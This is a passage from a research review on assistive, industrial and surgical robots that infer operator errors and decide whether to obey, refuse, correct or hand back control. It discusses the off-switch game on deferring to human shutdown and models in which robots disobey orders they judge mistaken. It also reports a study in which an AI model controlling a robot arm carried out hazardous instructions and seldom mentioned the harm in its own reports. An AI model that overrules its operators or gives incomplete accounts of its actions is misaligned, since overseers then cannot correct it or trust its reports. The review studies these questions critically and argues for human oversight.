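Slips are the easiest errors to infer, because the operator's plan is sound. *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots* (Gopinath, Nejati Javaremi and Argall, 2020) examines slips made with a sip-and-puff device, a straw that people with severe paralysis use to steer a wheelchair or robot. The device recognises four signals: a hard or soft sip and a hard or soft puff. Two move the robot, and the other two switch between directions of movement. Tiredness, stress or saliva in the straw can easily turn one signal into another.

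Their model separates the breath the user intended from the breath the device measured. It combines how likely each action is at this point in the task, which breath the user thinks produces that action, and how often this user's breaths come out wrong. The researchers estimate the last two for each person in short tests, for example by asking for a soft puff and recording what arrives. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability of each action:

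P(action | measured breath) ∝ P(action) × Σ P(measured breath | intended breath) × P(intended breath | action)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and the sum runs over every breath the user might have intended.

Suppose a hard puff switches direction and a soft puff moves the robot forward. At a corner, the model gives a 90% probability to switching and 10% to moving forward, but the device measures a soft puff. If this user's hard puffs come out soft 20% of the time and her soft puffs come out soft 90% of the time, switching scores 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and moving forward scores 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. She is therefore twice as likely to have meant a hard puff as a soft one, assuming she remembers which puff does what.

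The software intervenes only if the inferred breath differs from the measured one and the remaining uncertainty is low enough. Two-to-one odds that the puff was a slip might not be enough. If the model had given switching a 99% probability at that corner, the same puff would be a slip with a probability of about 96%. The robot's confidence therefore depends largely on what it expects the user ought to do next.

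Gopinath and colleagues compared two ways of using the inference. In filtering mode, the robot blocks a command that it classes as a slip. In corrective mode, it carries out the inferred command instead. Ten people steered a simulated robot along set paths, with 120 trials in each mode and 120 without help. Corrective mode was the fastest, with more successful trials and a lower workload. Filtering was slower than no help, possibly because blocked users had to stop and work out the right breath. Without help, users could reach the right setting by switching several times in quick succession. Participants still felt more efficient with filtering than without help.

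Correcting therefore worked better than refusing, but the conditions were favourable. The paths were fixed and the software knew the best sequence of switches, so it could treat any departure as a slip. In daily life, a user may leave the expected path because she has changed her mind. In the researchers' computer simulations, help also lost much of its advantage when users misremembered what each breath did.

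A robot that looks for mistakes also has to know the goal. Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin point out that in a nuclear glovebox, nobody knows exactly what a waste canister contains until an operator empties it, so the operator has to decide parts of the task while doing it. A robot that compared each movement with a plan written beforehand could mistake a sensible change of plan for an error.

The operator can state the goal instead of leaving the robot to guess. Rodriguez, Mazza and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Conditioned Behavioral Cloning for Autonomous Endoscope Guidance*, note that a robot cannot always infer from the scene what a surgeon wants the camera to do, so they built a camera robot that takes requests in words. In preliminary tests on artificial anatomy, it succeeded every time at focusing, giving an overview and stopping. It succeeded 80% of the time at finding or following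 an instrument tip, and 50% of the time at levelling the horizon. But stating a goal takes effort, and a surgeon cannot announce the purpose of every cut.

### When disobedience helps

A robot can also learn an operator's goals from past commands. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, a robot that does this serves an error-prone person better on average than one that always obeys.

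Suppose a care robot brings meals to a man who wants to limit his salt. Each dish has measurable features, such as salt, sugar and temperature, and its value to him is a weighted sum of these features. He knows the weights, but the robot must estimate them from his orders. In the model, he is "noisily rational": the probability that he orders a dish is proportional to exp(value/β). A larger β makes his choices more random. If β is 2 and one of two dishes is worth 4 units more to him, he orders it 88% of the time.

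After someone has placed dozens of low-salt orders, the robot has a good estimate of their preferences. If they then order the saltiest soup, the robot can infer that they probably pressed the wrong button. Random errors tend to cancel out over many orders, so this inference is more reliable than a single order. In simulations, the robot obeyed less as it gained experience, until it followed only the best orders, and its advantage over a robot that always obeyed grew. More erratic people stood to gain more in the end, but the robot took longer to learn their preferences.

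The proof assumes that the robot's model includes everything the person cares about. If the man ordered the salty soup for his visiting daughter and the robot has no variable for guests, it will class his sound order as an error. Milli and colleagues found in simulations that robots whose models lacked relevant features disobeyed too often and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features did much less harm. It made the robots more obedient, and they still outperformed robots that always obeyed.

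The researchers propose a test for features missing from the robot's model. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks how often its estimation method, given each order alone, would have chosen the same action. A method that picks whichever preferences best explain the orders should nearly always agree, so frequent disagreement suggests that the model is missing something and that the robot should keep obeying. In simulations, the test protected the person when features were missing and did little harm when they were not. It cannot catch every gap in the model, and the researchers conclude that for now robots should err on the side of obedience.

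Random errors of this kind resemble slips. Mistakes are less likely to cancel out, because a person with a false belief acts on it repeatedly. If the man wrongly thinks that the soup is low in salt, he will order it every week and the robot will infer that he likes salt. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that people are not truly noisily rational.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents a related model of how much weight a robot should give to a human's objection. In the model, a robot can take an action but is unsure whether it would benefit the human. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to stop it.

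Suppose an action is worth either +10 or −10 to the human, and the robot estimates a 60% chance that it is +10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the human always judges correctly, waiting for the human to allow or stop the action is worth 6, because the human stops it whenever it would do harm. If the human judges correctly 80% of the time, waiting is worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 10 = 4, which is still better than acting. But if the robot's estimate rises to 95%, acting is worth 9 and waiting only 7.5. When the possible gain and loss are equal, the robot should wait only if the human is right more often than the robot expects to be when deciding alone.

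Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool and should not offer the child an off switch. The opposite case is a surgeon who knows more about the operation than the robot does. An overconfident robot can leave the human worse off. If it is right only 60% of the time when it is 95% confident, it will bypass a human who is right 80% of the time. A robot with too little confidence is useless because it keeps asking. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the result as a fine balance.

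In both models the robot values only what the human values, so it gains nothing from refusal itself and has no incentive to enter the safety trap in Hornig and Mirsky's game. Neither model includes a method for estimating harm reliably. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) would also exempt the shutdown order from the calculation, treating it as an emergency stop whose value does not depend on the task, which is how factories already use the red button.

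### Detecting errors in surgical video

Surgery is a demanding test of whether software can recognise operator errors, and the results so far are poor. *CARES* (Low, Zhuo and colleagues, 2025) tested several systems on videos of surgeons stitching during robotic prostate operations. It scored them by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of clips with errors that a system flags and the share of error-free clips that it leaves alone. Guessing scores 50%.

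| System | First set of videos | Second set of videos |
|---|---|---|
| General vision-language models | 47–50% | 49–51% |
| CARES, which combines several AI agents | 59.1% | 55.9% |
| SEDMamba, trained on surgical errors | 62.2% | 60.3% |

A system with a balanced accuracy of 60% might catch 60% of errors and wrongly flag 40% of sound actions. In the invented example of 10,000 commands, it would stop 30 unsafe commands and block 3,980 safe ones. It would do more harm than good even if blocking a safe command did only a hundredth as much harm as carrying out an unsafe one.

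Many of the errors in these videos are also minor. In the 20 videos that Low and colleagues labelled themselves, surgeons made an error in 30% of the frames, often only a repeated attempt with the needle or an instrument out of view. Only 14 of the 915 errors involved damaging tissue or handling it poorly, so a system has few examples of the errors that would best justify an intervention. The labels are also uncertain, as the disagreements between Boal and colleagues' trained assessors showed.

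A newer system, described in *Real-Time Multimodal Activity-Aware Error Detection in Robot-Assisted Surgery* (Roodabeh, Li and Alemzadeh, 2026), appears to do better. It combines video with written descriptions of surgical actions and typical errors, and it processes a two-second window in about 36 milliseconds, fast enough to use during an operation. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was 0.760 on laboratory exercises when it also had data on the instruments' movements. It scored 0.746 on real prostate operations, where it had only video and text.

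The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because the software classified only 62.3% of the windows from real operations correctly. Together, the two scores imply that at least 55% of the test windows contained an error, although the paper reports about 40% for the whole dataset. With errors in at least 55% of windows, a program that flagged every window would have an F1 score of at least 0.71. The test also covered only stitching, and Roodabeh and colleagues say they have not yet shown that the method works in less structured procedures.

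Surgeons miss errors too, so a detector does not have to be perfect to be useful. Ryu, Kamada and colleagues (2026), in *AI‐Assisted Recognition of Actual Ureteral and Pancreatic Injuries in Laparoscopic Colorectal Surgery*, showed 150 surgeons five short videos of keyhole bowel operations, three of which contained a real injury. Half of the surgeons saw the ordinary videos, and the rest saw versions in which AI software had coloured in the ureter (the tube that carries urine from the kidney) or the pancreas.

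| | With AI colouring | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the first ureter injury | 40.0% | 22.7% |
| Recognised it as it happened | 20.0% | 5.3% |
| Recognised the second ureter injury | 50.7% | 28.0% |
| Recognised it as it happened | 18.7% | 4.0% |
| Recognised the pancreas injury | 77.3% | 70.7% |

The differences were statistically significant for the ureter but not for the pancreas. The colouring did not significantly change how often surgeons reported an injury in the two videos that had none. The software supplied information about the anatomy and left a person to judge whether the operating surgeon was making a mistake, which avoids the hardest part of the problem. Even with the colouring, about four in five surgeons did not recognise the ureter injuries as they happened. The surgeons in the study watched recordings rather than operating, none of the operations was robotic, and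 the researchers' affiliations include the software's maker.

### Skill at surgery and judgement about surgeons

Robots have made more progress at performing surgery themselves. *ArthroCut* (2026) describes how the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) stitched soft tissue in live animals under supervision, with more consistent results than human surgeons. In later experiments on pigs, a robot joined sections of small bowel by keyhole surgery and recovered from disturbances. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026) reports that a robot sharing control with people removed the appendix in three of four live rabbits. It had learned from 849 demonstrations that surgeons recorded in live animals with sensors on their ordinary instruments.

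The operation succeeded in three of four attempts in the rabbit experiment, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 20% to 99%. The experiment therefore shows that the operation is possible, but not that it is reliable. Training beforehand on tissue outside the body did not change any of the robot's decisions in the live animals. This suggests that good results on models or removed organs may be weak evidence of performance in a patient.

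A robot that can perform an operation may still be unable to judge how someone else performs it. If it has learned one good way to remove an appendix, it can notice when a surgeon does something different, but the difference may be an error, another sound technique, or a response to unusual anatomy. Autonomous surgery is useful evidence that a robot can track tissue and instruments to some extent, because it must do so to complete a step, but it is weak evidence that the robot could safely overrule a surgeon.

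### Brain signals

The operator's reaction is another source of evidence. When people notice an error, their brains produce an error-related potential, a change in voltage that electrodes on the scalp can detect. It typically has a negative peak about 80 milliseconds after the error, then a larger positive wave between 200 and 500 milliseconds. The response is involuntary, so a robot could use it without waiting for the operator to press a button.

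*Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration* (Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy, 2026) reviews 13 laboratory studies of detecting errors from brain signals. Average detection accuracy ranged from 54% to 87.2%. The lowest figure came from a test with two participants, who supervised a robot choosing where to drill. The robot used their brain signals to detect that it had chosen wrongly, then used signals from their arm muscles to determine which way to move. The combined system reached 97.3% of the correct targets, so a weak signal can still be useful alongside another source of information.

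In most of these studies, researchers programmed the robot to err in 20% to 35% of trials, far more often than a working robot should. Suppose a detector is right 80% of the time, whether or not the robot has made an error. About 63% of its alarms would be correct if the robot erred in 30% of its actions, but only 2% would be correct if the robot erred in 1 in 200. The signal also weakens when the operator is bored or has a heavy mental workload, and both are common in supervisory work.

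Brain signals could be most useful just after an intervention. If a robot refuses a command and the operator's brain registers an error, the refusal may have been unjustified. However, the signal shows only that the operator perceived an error. After a slip, it may mean that the operator has noticed pressing the wrong key. An operator who has made a mistake still believes that the command was right, so a justified refusal could produce the same signal as an unjustified one. The robot therefore could not tell from the signal alone whether its refusal was justified.

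### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX crashes show the danger of software acting on a doubtful sensor reading as if it were certain. The aircraft's MCAS software tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down when the wings met the air at too steep an angle. Boeing added it to make the aircraft handle like earlier 737s. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time.

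On Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, a faulty calibration made the sensor that MCAS relied on read about 21 degrees too high, according to the 2019 final report by Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the captain countered it more than 20 times before the crew lost control. All 189 people on board died. The day before, another crew had met the same fault on the same aircraft, switched off the motor that moved the tail, and landed safely. In March 2019, MCAS acted on another false reading on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed and killed 157 people.

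The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had relied on pilots to recognise and counter an unwanted MCAS command. Boeing's simulator tests had not reproduced the other alarms that a failed sensor would also set off. Pilots could reverse each MCAS intervention, but they first had to work out what was happening amid several warnings. Boeing had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

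MCAS did not estimate how likely its reading was to be wrong. A dangerously steep angle is rare in ordinary airline flying, so a sudden extreme reading from one sensor may well be a fault, especially if the other sensor disagrees. Each new activation relied on the same faulty sensor, so it added no independent evidence of danger. The captain's repeated corrections were evidence of a problem with the intervention, but they only made MCAS pause before it acted again. The redesigned software, which the US Federal Aviation Administration approved in 2020, compares both sensors and switches itself off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It also acts only once for each steep-angle event, and pilots can always overpower it with the control column.

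The MCAS crashes apply best to robots that correct commands or take over where stopping is unsafe. If a surgical robot withdrew an instrument because one force sensor had drifted, it could tear tissue that the surgeon was holding correctly. The crashes are less relevant to whether a machine can recognise a bad plan, since MCAS reacted to an angle reading and did not assess what the pilots were trying to do. A second sensor can expose a false reading, or a registration error in bone surgery. But if a surgeon pulls hard on tissue for a good reason, two working force sensors will show the same force without showing the reason for it.

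## How operators respond to being corrected or overruled

Even a robot that never misjudged a command could make work less safe if operators resisted it, switched it off, or paid less attention because they expected it to catch their errors.

Some experiments measure whether people like an intervention, others measure how well they work with it, and a few test how they cope when it fails. A good result on one does not guarantee a good result on the others. A worker might enjoy having a robot plan the shift, and finish sooner as a result, but not know what to do when the robot breaks down.

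### Letting the robot assign the work

In *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams*, Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues expected people to be happiest when they shared decisions with a robot. In a mock factory, 24 participants each built a Lego model with a mobile robot and a human assistant. Each team had to fetch, inspect and assemble eight kits of parts, with only two fetching stations and a ten-minute limit on each kit.

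Each participant tried assigning all the tasks, choosing only their own, and letting the robot assign everything. The robot decided the order of the tasks in every case.

| Average time | Participant assigns all tasks | Participant chooses own tasks | Robot assigns all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 315 s | 108 s | 30 s |
| Assembly | 582 s | 564 s | 520 s |

Giving the robot full authority cut the total time from about 15 minutes to just over 9, mostly by shortening the planning. Participants also liked this arrangement best and were most willing to work with the robot again under it. One participant called planning for three workers "a headache". A few disagreed, including one who found something "soul-sucking" about taking the thinking away from workers.

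The comparison favours the robot, because participants planned on paper and had no practice at it. They were also students and young professionals whose jobs were not at stake. More importantly, the robot took over the planning before the work started and never rejected a participant's order. People may find being overruled harder to accept, as drivers did in Inagaki's simulator when the car blocked a lane change. Some of Gombolay's participants suggested that the robot should assign the tasks but let people override it.

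The researchers then repeated the experiment with a person in the robot's role, while the same software secretly made the plans. Participants felt more mutual trust and respect with the person than with the robot. When participants chose only their own tasks, those working with a person took on about 11% less work than the software would have given them, while those working with the robot took on about 12% more. Gombolay and colleagues suggest that people underestimate how long their own work will take, and do so more when their partner is a robot. Operators who keep control may therefore leave a capable robot with too little to do.

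### Tools that contradict their users

A handheld robot can contradict its user more directly. It resembles a power tool with a motorised tip. The user carries it to the work, and the robot does the precise positioning. *The design and evaluation of a cooperative handheld robot* (Gregg-Smith and Mayol-Cuevas, 2015) compared different levels of automation in such a tool. IEEE Spectrum's *Robotic Tools Understand What You Want to Do, Help You Do It* reports that everyone preferred the automatic mode for a painting task. Opinions were divided on a tiling task because some users liked having more control over where the tiles went.

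Users complained that the tool would not go where they wanted, especially in the semi-automatic mode, which required the most cooperation. One user felt less responsible for the result in automatic mode because a mistake would be "the robot's fault". This was only one user's comment, but an operator who feels this way may check the work less carefully.

Mayol-Cuevas (2022), in *Rebellion and Disobedience as Useful Tools in Human-Robot Interaction Research*, describes a tool that refuses incorrect actions. When a user laying a tile pattern reaches for another black tile but the pattern needs no more of them, the tool does not pick it up and instead points to the stack of red tiles. Mayol-Cuevas argues that a smart drill could similarly refuse to drill through a pipe shown on the floor plans. The tile example is only a demonstration, so it does not show whether refusals reduced errors or how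 users felt about being refused.

*Rebellion and Obedience* (Stolzenwald and Mayol-Cuevas, 2019) measured how people react to a handheld robot that contradicts them. The robot tracked the user's gaze to predict which block they would pick up next and where they would put it. In one mode it moved toward the predicted target, in another toward the target the user seemed least likely to want, and in a third toward a target chosen at random. Twenty people tried all three modes, but the analysis covers 18 because the gaze tracking failed for two.

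Users were significantly more frustrated when the robot went against their predicted choice than when it followed it (p = 0.019), but overall workload and the number of blocks completed per minute did not differ significantly between the two conditions. Some users struggled against the contrary robot and had to correct its movements. Others began to follow its lead, and one found this easier "because I did not have to think much".

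The contrary robot chose other valid targets, so it prevented no errors. The experiment therefore measures how irritating it is to be contradicted when the contradiction brings no benefit. The users who followed the robot's lead may be a greater concern than those who complained, since they might also follow a robot that was wrong.

### Does a reason make a refusal acceptable?

Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, gave 54 people, mostly young adults in Ukraine, ten written scenarios in which someone gives a robot a risky order. In one, a supervisor asks the robot to carry a crate stacked above its rated capacity. The robot obeys, refuses because it is worried about hurting someone, or refuses and offers to bring a dolly. For each order, participants saw one of these responses, chosen at random.

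On a seven-point scale, participants' average trust rating was 2.84 for the obedient robot, 6.11 for the robot that expressed concern, and 6.20 for the one that offered an alternative. Participants judged offering an alternative to be the safest response and expressing concern to be the most empathetic.

These ratings show that people prefer a justified refusal to dangerous obedience, at least in theory. They do not show how much the stated reason contributed to that preference, because the robot never refused without giving one. The robot also never refused a sound order, which is when an operator would have the most cause to object.

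A robot's explanation for a refusal should help operators accept justified refusals and override wrong ones. If a persuasive explanation makes operators accept both, it increases obedience to the robot without making the work safer. To test whether explanations help operators distinguish the two, researchers would have to vary whether the refusal is right and whether the robot explains it, then record which refusals operators override.

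Kuzmenko and Shvai also trained software to respond to orders from simulated users, and concluded that explaining refusals helps sustain trust. But they programmed the simulated users' trust to rise by a set amount after an explanation, so the result follows partly from the simulation's design and is weak evidence about real people.

People may be less comfortable with the general idea of disobedient robots than with a robot refusing a particular order. *Security Considerations in AI-Robotics* (2023) describes a survey in which 176 Americans watched videos of robots. They found robots that could disregard human commands more threatening than robots that could only obey. In Kuzmenko and Shvai's scenarios, by contrast, every order was clearly risky, which may be why participants trusted the robots that refused.

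### Taking over from a faulty robot

*Error recovery in wearable robotic Co-Grasping* (Chang, Torres and Stuart, 2025) tested whether people could take over when a robot failed. Nine participants wore a gripper on the forearm that closed when a motor turned or when the wearer bent their wrist back. They said "close" to start the motor, which a researcher secretly operated. Each participant moved nine foam blocks between two sets of platforms, and repeated this nine times.

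In the middle three rounds, the motor stopped too early in 12 of the 27 grasps, after 20% to 60% of the movement needed. Participants usually finished the grasp themselves. They dropped no more than one block per round on average, and neither their workload nor their speed changed significantly from the first three rounds.

Participants' trust in the device rose from 69% to 86% after they first used it, then fell significantly when the errors began, even though participants could correct them. Trust returned to its earlier level in the last three rounds, when the motor worked properly again. An operator can therefore lose trust in a robot without performing worse, and a short period of reliable operation may restore that trust.

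None of the participants moved their wrist while the motor was running, even after they had seen it fail. They waited for it to stop and then closed the remaining gap. Once the motor became reliable again, they went back to leaving the whole grasp to it. Waiting did little harm with a foam block, but it could be dangerous if a robot were moving a cutting tool the wrong way.

The conditions also made recovery easy. The researchers had warned participants that the device might malfunction and shown them how to respond. The errors were frequent and easy to see, whereas a factory worker might encounter the first failure after months of reliable service. The motor also stopped, which left the wearer free to act. A robot that wrongly overrules its operator may keep counteracting their actions, as MCAS did with the pilots of the 737 MAX.

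### Feeling in control

Operators can feel less in control even when a robot helps them perform better. Collier and colleagues found this in an experiment that measured participants' sense of agency with questions such as whether the assistive arm had moved as if it were obeying their will. Paths tended to be longer and less direct in attempts where participants felt more in control (r = 0.52).

People are not very good at judging how much a robot is helping. When its share of control in two grasps differed by 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, most participants thought the shares were equal. At a difference of 0.2 or more, most could tell which was higher. A robot could therefore make small corrections without the operator noticing. This would avoid annoying operators, but they might overestimate their own skill and discover this only when the help stopped. Collier and colleagues cite an experiment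 in which people took credit for an improvement even though they knew they had been helped.

Participants who could set the robot's share of control with a dial chose a level close to 0.5 in 54% of attempts. This is weak evidence that people want to share control equally, because the dial started at 0.5 and participants did not adjust it during the task in two-thirds of attempts.

These results rely on questionnaires, which record what people conclude about their control. Psychologists can also measure the sense of agency indirectly by asking people to estimate the delay between an action and its effect. People tend to give a shorter estimate when they caused the effect themselves. Collier and colleagues propose a measure that a robot could calculate as it works: the angle between the movement the user commands and the movement the arm makes. Larger angles went with a lower sense of agency,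 so a robot might use the angle to detect when its corrections are becoming intrusive.

Who controls the robot also matters. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025) surveyed 21 people about robots doing household tasks. Involving a third party in programming or operating the robot reduced their sense of agency more than letting the robot act autonomously. Participants also cared more about keeping their sense of agency when a task seemed riskier. The sample was small, and household users may differ from factory workers or surgeons. If the pattern holds at work, operators may most resent limits set by a manufacturer, particularly in dangerous tasks, where designers have the strongest reasons to impose them.

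### Relying on the safety net

Complacency means checking a machine less carefully than its reliability warrants. In a 2016 experiment by Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech, a robot guided people to a meeting room, and then a fire alarm sounded and smoke filled the corridor. All 26 participants followed the robot during the apparent emergency, although it had guided half of them badly a few minutes earlier. The robot only gave directions and did not overrule anybody, but people who defer to a robot this readily may also fail to reverse a wrong intervention.

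Risk compensation means taking more risks because one feels protected. The best-known evidence comes from driving. In the 1980s, researchers in Munich compared taxis with and without anti-lock brakes, which keep the wheels from locking when the driver brakes hard. Over three years, the taxis with anti-lock brakes did not have fewer accidents, and their drivers took bends more sharply.

Automatic emergency braking has a much better record. In 2017, Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research organisation funded by insurers, found that cars that only warned the driver ran into the vehicle in front 27% less often than cars with neither warnings nor automatic braking. Cars with both did so 50% less often. These figures come from ordinary roads, so they already reflect any carelessness the systems encouraged in drivers. They are some of the best evidence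 that an intervention can remain useful after people adapt to it.

One possible reason for the difference is that drivers can take advantage of anti-lock brakes whenever they brake hard, whereas emergency braking acts only when a crash is imminent. A cobot's protective stop could have either effect. If the arm halts smoothly whenever a hand comes near, a worker may start reaching past it to save a few seconds, and a single missed detection could then injure her. She may also trigger the stop many times in a shift, so she has far more chances to learn to rely on it than a driver has with emergency braking.

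### Skills that fade

Bainbridge warned that operators lose skills when a machine does the work. Recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, where doctors use a camera to search the bowel for growths. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres that had introduced AI software to highlight possible growths. They compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before and the three months after its introduction, 1,443 in total. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones.

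The study was not randomised, so changes in patients or workload could explain part of the fall. The software also only points things out and leaves every decision to the doctor. The result is most relevant to robots that look for danger on the operator's behalf. If a robot always warned a surgeon about nearby arteries, the surgeon might gradually stop looking for them.

Some skills survive a lack of practice better than others. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Surgeons who rely on a robot's boundaries might keep their manual skill but become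 worse at judging where it is safe to cut. Airline pilots must also pass regular simulator checks, which may preserve skills that other operators would lose.

The robot experiments were too short to detect such changes. Participants in Gombolay's experiment worked with the robot for a single 90-minute session, and the researchers call for a longer study because preferences may change when people work with a robot every day. To measure skill loss, researchers could follow factory workers or surgeons for months, periodically switch off the robot's interventions under safe conditions, and compare their errors with those of colleagues who never had its help.

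## Design rules proposed for robots that intervene

How a robot intervenes affects whether operators cooperate with it or bypass it. Engineers, regulators and researchers have therefore proposed rules for how a robot should warn, refuse, stop and return control. Most of these rules are compatible with any of the four positions.

### Small changes and early warnings

Designers of safety filters want the robot to change the operator's command as little as possible. The robot can wait until the last moment and then take over completely, or step in earlier and more gently. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches with 83 people in a car-racing simulator. A "last-resort" filter replaced the driver's input with its own only when the car was about to lose its last chance of avoiding a failure. A gentler filter looked for the safe input closest to the driver's.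 Each participant drove for ten minutes with one of the filters or with no help.

The gentler filter was active more often than the last-resort filter (30.3% of the time against 19.7%) but changed the driver's input less on average (0.184 against 0.305 on the researchers' scale). Drivers felt significantly more in control with the gentler filter, and those using it left the track significantly less often than drivers without help. The two filters did not differ significantly in safety. Frequent small corrections therefore seem easier to accept than less frequent, larger ones, at least in a simulator, where crashes cause no injuries.

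The rule requires the robot to estimate the remaining safety margin continuously, and it fails if the robot's map is wrong. Oh and colleagues warn that the filter reacts only to immediate threats and that drivers may come to rely on it. Operators may also miss small corrections, as Collier's participants often did, so the robot should make its corrections noticeable.

Another rule is to warn or ask the operator before intervening, if there is time. Billings wanted aircraft to request confirmation of irreversible actions, and Mirsky and Stone include a request for clarification in their mediation step. Oh and colleagues suggest adding cues that coach the driver before the filter has to act. The European Union's Machinery Regulation applies the rule narrowly. If one control can perform several actions, the machine must display the chosen action and, where necessary, ask the operator to confirm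 it.

To follow this rule, the robot has to estimate how much time is left. A warning can prevent harm only if:

time until harm > time for the operator to respond + time for the robot to stop

A rule that the robot must ask the operator before intervening works only if there is time for an answer. An instrument 12 millimetres from an artery and moving towards it at 4 millimetres a second reaches it in 3 seconds, which is long enough if the surgeon needs 1.5 seconds to respond and the robot needs 0.1 seconds to stop. At 20 millimetres a second, the instrument reaches the artery in 0.6 seconds, so the robot would have to act first and explain afterwards. The rule also fails if the robot asks so often that operators confirm without reading the requests.

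When an AI model controls the robot, engineers can also ask the model whether to carry out an instruction before the robot moves. *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (2026) describes a model that received hazardous instructions in 15 trials with a low-cost robot arm. It attempted the dangerous action every time and completed it in four trials. When the researchers showed it the same camera images and asked whether to proceed before the first movement, it declined all 15 hazardous instructions and none of 15 harmless ones. A separate check before moving may restore caution that models lose when they control a robot. But 15 trials are too few to establish how reliable the check is, and a check made before the task cannot catch a danger that appears during it.

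### Reasons the operator can check

Slavkovik and colleagues consider refusal irresponsible unless the robot gives a reason that justifies it. The evidence for that reason should depend on the type of refusal. A robot that could not do the task should report what it tried and what happened, and one that refuses on safety grounds should provide a safety analysis. A busy robot should identify the duty that takes priority. If the command breaks a rule, the robot should name the rule and its purpose.

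A surgeon cannot read a safety analysis while a patient is bleeding, so a robot could start with a few words and give details on request. Mirsky cites research in which operators trusted a system more and performed better when they could request information as needed than when they received explanations in a fixed sequence. The warning "Hand detected beside the left clamp" is more useful than "unsafe" because the operator can look at the clamp and check.

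The Machinery Regulation adopts part of this rule. Where relevant, machines whose behaviour changes through learning must communicate their planned actions to operators in a comprehensible way, such as what they are going to do and why. This requirement does not specifically mention refusals.

### Stopping safely and handing back control

A robot that refuses a command must do something else, even if it only stands still. The Machinery Regulation requires an emergency stop to halt the dangerous process as quickly as possible without creating additional risks, and to trigger protective movements where necessary. It exempts machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk.

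Designers have to choose a fallback for each stage of a task. A robot arm carrying a part can usually stand still, but if it has trapped someone's hand, it must release the pressure. A surgical clamp holding a blood vessel shut should stay closed, while a cutting tool should stop cutting. A wheelchair halfway across a road should normally finish crossing. This approach fails if the robot misjudges the stage and, for example, opens a clamp that is preventing a haemorrhage.

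The robot should also return control in a way the operator can predict. The F-16's ground-avoidance system does so after a brief climb, whereas MCAS kept repeating the same wrong correction. Problems can also arise if the operator's hands move during the intervention. Suppose a surgical robot scales hand movements down to a third, and the surgeon's hands drift by 15 millimetres while the instruments are frozen. If the robot immediately matched the new hand position when it resumed, the instrument tip would jump 5 millimetres. The robot should close the gap slowly or have the surgeon realign the controls first.

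The timing of a handover also matters. Mirsky gives the example of a robot that stitches a wound by itself and calls the surgeon if it meets unexpected bleeding. This leaves the difficult part to the person with the better judgement, but the surgeon has to take over in an emergency after a period of watching, which is the problem Bainbridge described.

### Records and protection against misuse

Investigators of an intervention need a record of both the operator's command and the robot's movement to distinguish a surgeon's slip from a false correction by the robot. The record should also contain the sensor readings, the reason the robot gave and the identity of anyone who reversed the intervention.

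*Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026) calls for structured logs and for safety checks that engineers can test separately from the rest of the system. The paper assessed 324 AI models for robots against 149 criteria for industrial use, using software that relied on a language model for much of the scoring. Even the best models met only about a tenth of the criteria, and safety was among the areas developers neglected most.

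An AI model's own account of its actions is a poor substitute for a record of commands and movements. In *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*, the harm was mentioned in only 3 of the 464 reports the model produced while controlling the robot. Of the 44 cautious sentences in those reports, 42 were about the robot's own motion, such as raising the gripper to avoid dragging a knife.

For machines that learn, the Machinery Regulation requires records of the safety software's decisions to be kept for a year. A separate log of safety software versions and related interventions must cover five years. Both are solely for showing the authorities that a machine complies with the regulation, so a factory that wanted to find out why its robot kept refusing correct commands might need a fuller record than the law requires.

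Attackers or impatient colleagues may misuse both interventions and reversals. Mirsky wants a second layer of protection against attackers, who might, for instance, fake an emergency to make a robot leave its fenced area. Under the Machinery Regulation, neither operators nor learning software may change safety settings if the change could create a danger, and machines must collect evidence of software tampering. Reversals need protection too, since some of the models in Alt's tests gave way to simple reassurance. But a surgeon cannot type a password during a haemorrhage, so it makes more sense to verify their identity before the operation.

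EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to add to the regulation the duties for high-risk AI that the Digital Omnibus moved out of the AI Act. Until then, manufacturers can rely on standards developed for the AI Act. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* calls this a "two-year limbo" and objects that standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee. The regulation's general requirements still take effect in January 2027, including one that reasonably foreseeable human errors must not lead to hazardous situations.

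### Which refusals an operator may reverse

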